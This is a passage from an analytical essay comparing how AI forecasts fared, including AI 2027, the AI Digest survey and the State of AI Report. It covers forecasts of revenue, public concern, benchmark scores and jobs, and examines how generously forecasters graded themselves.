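Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw. Applying that multiple to $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion and removed 40% of the error. Epoch AI makes a smaller correction, to $19.2 billion, by using threefold growth, the upper end of what many respondents had assumed. Most of the error remains under either correction because revenue grew about 4.8-fold during the year.

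Respondents might also have confused annualized revenue with total revenue for the year, which is lower when sales are growing. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations and found that nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two clearly referred to the yearly total, and the other 22 were vague. Confusion probably mattered little, since the starting figures were annualized and anyone who multiplied them would have gotten an annualized forecast.

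*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, came closer. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario, which both helped write, with what had happened by the end of 2025. The scenario gave the leading AI company an annualized revenue of $18 billion, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It also had the company's valuation reaching $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI's didn't reach that level until October. In a later exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers says that revenue has since moved further ahead of the forecast, while valuation has roughly caught up.

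The State of AI Report has underestimated some investment and overestimated some dealmaking. One of its worst recent misses was a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off because the robots lacked a market. It also predicted mergers between chip companies that never closed and waves of acquisitions that never got past rumors. In the editions from 2018 to 2024, its predictions about investment scored only 38%, counting partly correct predictions as half, compared with 75% for those about companies' products and behavior. Only four investment predictions were graded, so one more success would have raised that score considerably.

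### Public concern, politics and jobs

The AI Digest respondents underestimated revenue but overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI found the revenue result more striking, but the error about concern was proportionally larger. The concern forecast was more than three times the actual figure, while actual revenue was 1.9 times the forecast. A forecast of no change in public concern would have been within a quarter of a percentage point of the actual figure.

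The question is less informative because the percentages are so small. In a poll of 1,000 people, 0.4% is four people and 0.625% is about six. Many forecasters may just have picked a round number such as 1% or 2%. The forecasts above 5% are more informative, because some of the people who made them expected the public to become alarmed about AI's safety and its effects on the job market.

*AI 2027* was also wrong about how much AI would be on people's minds. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this forecast of public salience their biggest predictive error. They wonder whether they chose a poor measure, because AI seems to them much more salient than it did a year earlier. That is plausible, since a poll that asks for the single most important problem leaves out anyone who worries about AI but worries more about prices. Still, forecasters rarely look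 for faults in a measure that has proved them right, and a second poll question, chosen in advance, would have shown whether the measure caused the error.

One forecast about politics did better. In 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that opposition to data centers would spread rapidly across the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. According to the report's *The Calls We Got Right*, such opposition became a major campaign issue, and critics of data centers won primaries. In Georgia, debates for governor and attorney general covered the candidates' connections to data center projects. *The Calls We Got Right* graded the prediction as partial because it was published before the November elections, when part of the claim was still open. Even with the results, checking that part would require separating the effect of data centers from everything else that influences voters.

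The data center forecast and the poll results are compatible. People can campaign against a data center that might raise their power bills without considering technology the country's biggest problem. A forecast that "the public will turn against AI" could therefore be judged right or wrong depending on whether the grader looks at local campaigns or national polls.

The five records contain almost nothing about jobs. Taylor's list has one clear case, kimmonismus's failed prediction about Manus and white-collar jobs. The tournament's resolved questions cover nuclear and biological weapons, energy, carbon capture and AI progress, but not AI's effects on work or daily life. Two of the questions due in 2030 are about the share of people in rich countries who are in the labor force and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services. These are closer to AI's effects,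 though both figures will reflect many other causes.

A more specific LEAP question concerns the share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies who have no more than a year of experience. That share was 15% in 2019 and 2023, and had fallen to 7% by the time of the survey. The median expert expected it to stay close to 7% through 2040. Some panelists gave AI as a reason and others the wider economy, so even an accurate forecast would not establish the cause. The first target date is the end of 2026.

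### Forecasters who grade themselves

The State of AI Report has the longest of these records. Of 69 graded predictions, some dating from 2018, its writers count 33 as hits, 13 as partials and 23 as misses. The editions from 2022 onward account for 39 of these predictions, with 17 hits, 10 partials and 12 misses. The writers sort their earlier predictions into nine subjects, which include research, hardware and policy but not employment or economic growth.

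Some of the predictions counted as correct seem to have been scored generously. The writers had predicted that investors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI alignment organisations", groups that work on making AI do what people intend. They counted Anthropic's $450 million funding round as a success, although Anthropic also builds and sells AI models. They had also predicted that a major machine-learning conference or workshop would accept a paper generated by an AI system acting as a scientist, and they counted this as a success too. A paper generated by Sakana AI's system had passed a workshop's review threshold, but the researchers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

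Changing both verdicts to misses would lower the share of hits only from 48% to 45%. The choice of questions matters more, and the writers chose the questions as well as grading them. A prediction that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments counts as one hit, and so does a prediction that an open-source model would beat OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. The first was much safer, because governments rarely agree on binding rules within a year.

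Lifland and Kokotajlo compare actual progress with *AI 2027* in a single figure, the speed of actual progress as a percentage of the speed in the scenario. In February 2026 they put it at about 65% for the quantitative predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, and these were mostly on pace. Averaging all 15 individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead, so that computing power would not dominate the result. This is reasonable, since computing power is an input to AI rather than something AI does, but it makes the figure depend on their judgment of what matters.

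By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast. They had also changed the list of predictions, so the ten-point increase doesn't show that AI sped up by that much. Among other changes, they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. One of these was that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85%, but the best model reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the forecast gain. Removing such a low result raises the average even if nothing else changes.

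A wrong starting point also distorted the score for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up research at AI companies. The February score for this item was only 17%, according to the discussion on Second Thoughts. In replies on the AI Futures Project blog, the scenario's forecasters explain that they overestimated uplift in early 2025 because METR had not yet published a trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. They now think that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what they had believed it to be at the start of that year. In the AI Digest survey, by contrast, the outdated revenue figure was too low, which made the forecasts too low as well. Both cases show that a forecaster can be right about the rate of change and still misjudge the outcome.

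Very little of the 65% or the 75% concerns effects on society. Benchmarks, the length of coding tasks, uplift and computing power all describe AI or the companies building it. Revenue reflects what customers will pay, valuation reflects what investors expect, and public salience concerns people's opinions. The scenario's entry for late 2026 describes turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers, but both gradings came too early to assess it.

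### Looking right "based on vibes"

So far the gradings support Matthew Barnett's remark that *AI 2027* would look roughly right "based on vibes" until around 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, while the quantitative ones were running at 65% of the predicted pace. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favorable, calling the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and putting events about a month behind the scenario by the end of September. A one-month lag six months after publication implies a pace of about 83%.

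The qualitative predictions did better partly because they are easier to satisfy. In the scenario, coding and research agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, are "beginning to transform their professions". Lifland and Kokotajlo call the passage containing this prediction fairly accurate and cite the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which had passed $500 million a year by September 2025. That revenue shows that programmers were paying for the tool, but not how much their profession had changed. Other passages described things that were already true when the scenario came out, as its authors admit.

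In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a future in detail produces specific hypotheses, which are valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. *AI 2027* contains both kinds of statement, so readers may think it is coming true if they remember the general story, or that it is well behind if they check the benchmark scores.

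A reader who agrees with Barnett about the vibes therefore still learns nothing about unemployment. Better coding agents and richer AI companies match the early part of the scenario, but they don't show whether millions of people will lose their jobs later. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Events could keep seeming to match the scenario until then even if the economy stayed normal.

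The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast closer to the original dates. On 10 November 2026 it published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI's abilities as it improves itself. Because this forecast is about ability, it could come true inside a few companies before firms elsewhere have changed their hiring.

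### Which way the errors run

Some records show that forecasters expected too much from AI and others that they expected too little, even when the questions were only about what it can do.

| Record | Who graded it | Main type of question | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, 2025 | Epoch AI with the survey's organizers | Test scores, with a few questions on risk levels, revenue and public concern | Test scores mostly close; revenue too low; concern too high |
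| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | The institute that ran it | AI progress, weapons, climate technology | AI progress too low; climate technology too high |
| State of AI Report, editions from 2022 | Its writers | Companies, research, policy | Mixed; misses often too early |
| Taylor's list for 2025 | Taylor | AI's abilities | Too high in eight of eleven cases |
| *AI 2027*, up to August 2026 | Its authors | Test scores, computing power, uplift, revenue | Most progress too fast; revenue slightly too low; concern too high |

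The AI Digest survey also asked about some risks, using OpenAI's own ratings to settle the questions. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity risk, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. The ratings measure what OpenAI thinks its models could do, so even perfect forecasts of them would not show that people can predict how much harm AI will cause.

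Forecasts of AI's actual effects most clearly underestimated revenue growth and overestimated the growth of public concern. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world impacts partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. That fits revenue, since private companies release their figures irregularly. It explains less about public concern, because the previous year's poll would have been an excellent forecast. Many respondents seem to have assumed that if AI improved quickly, the public would notice quickly too.

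AI use varies too much between groups to fit a single pattern. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that coding agents would spread while assistants for general tasks, such as ordering food or filling in a budget, struggled to find users. A single forecast for "AI agents" would have hidden that difference. The date Amodei forecast for AI writing 90% of code was too early even at his own company.

The tournament's forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 were far too high. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Such machines need factories, cheap energy and paying customers, so the error is a reason for caution about forecasts for household robots more than for chatbots. It also shows that people who underestimate progress on one technology can badly overestimate it on another.

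AI revenue can far exceed forecasts without much effect on employment, because it started from almost nothing. At $30.4 billion a year, the three companies' sales equaled about 0.1% of the American economy. If all of that came from American employers, and every dollar spent replaced five dollars of pay, the lost pay would be about $150 billion, or roughly 1% of what employers spend on wages and benefits. In reality, many customers are abroad or pay for personal use, and many employers buy AI to help staff rather than replace them.

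That calculation also means that the small number of job losses up to 2025 is weak evidence about 2030. If revenue grew tenfold and each dollar still replaced five dollars of pay, the same calculation would give about 10%. But strong sales don't show that AI is replacing any pay, and the forecasters who got revenue wrong were not asked how much of it would replace workers' pay.

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited readers to forecast benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion for the end of the year, but not employment. The outcomes should be known soon.
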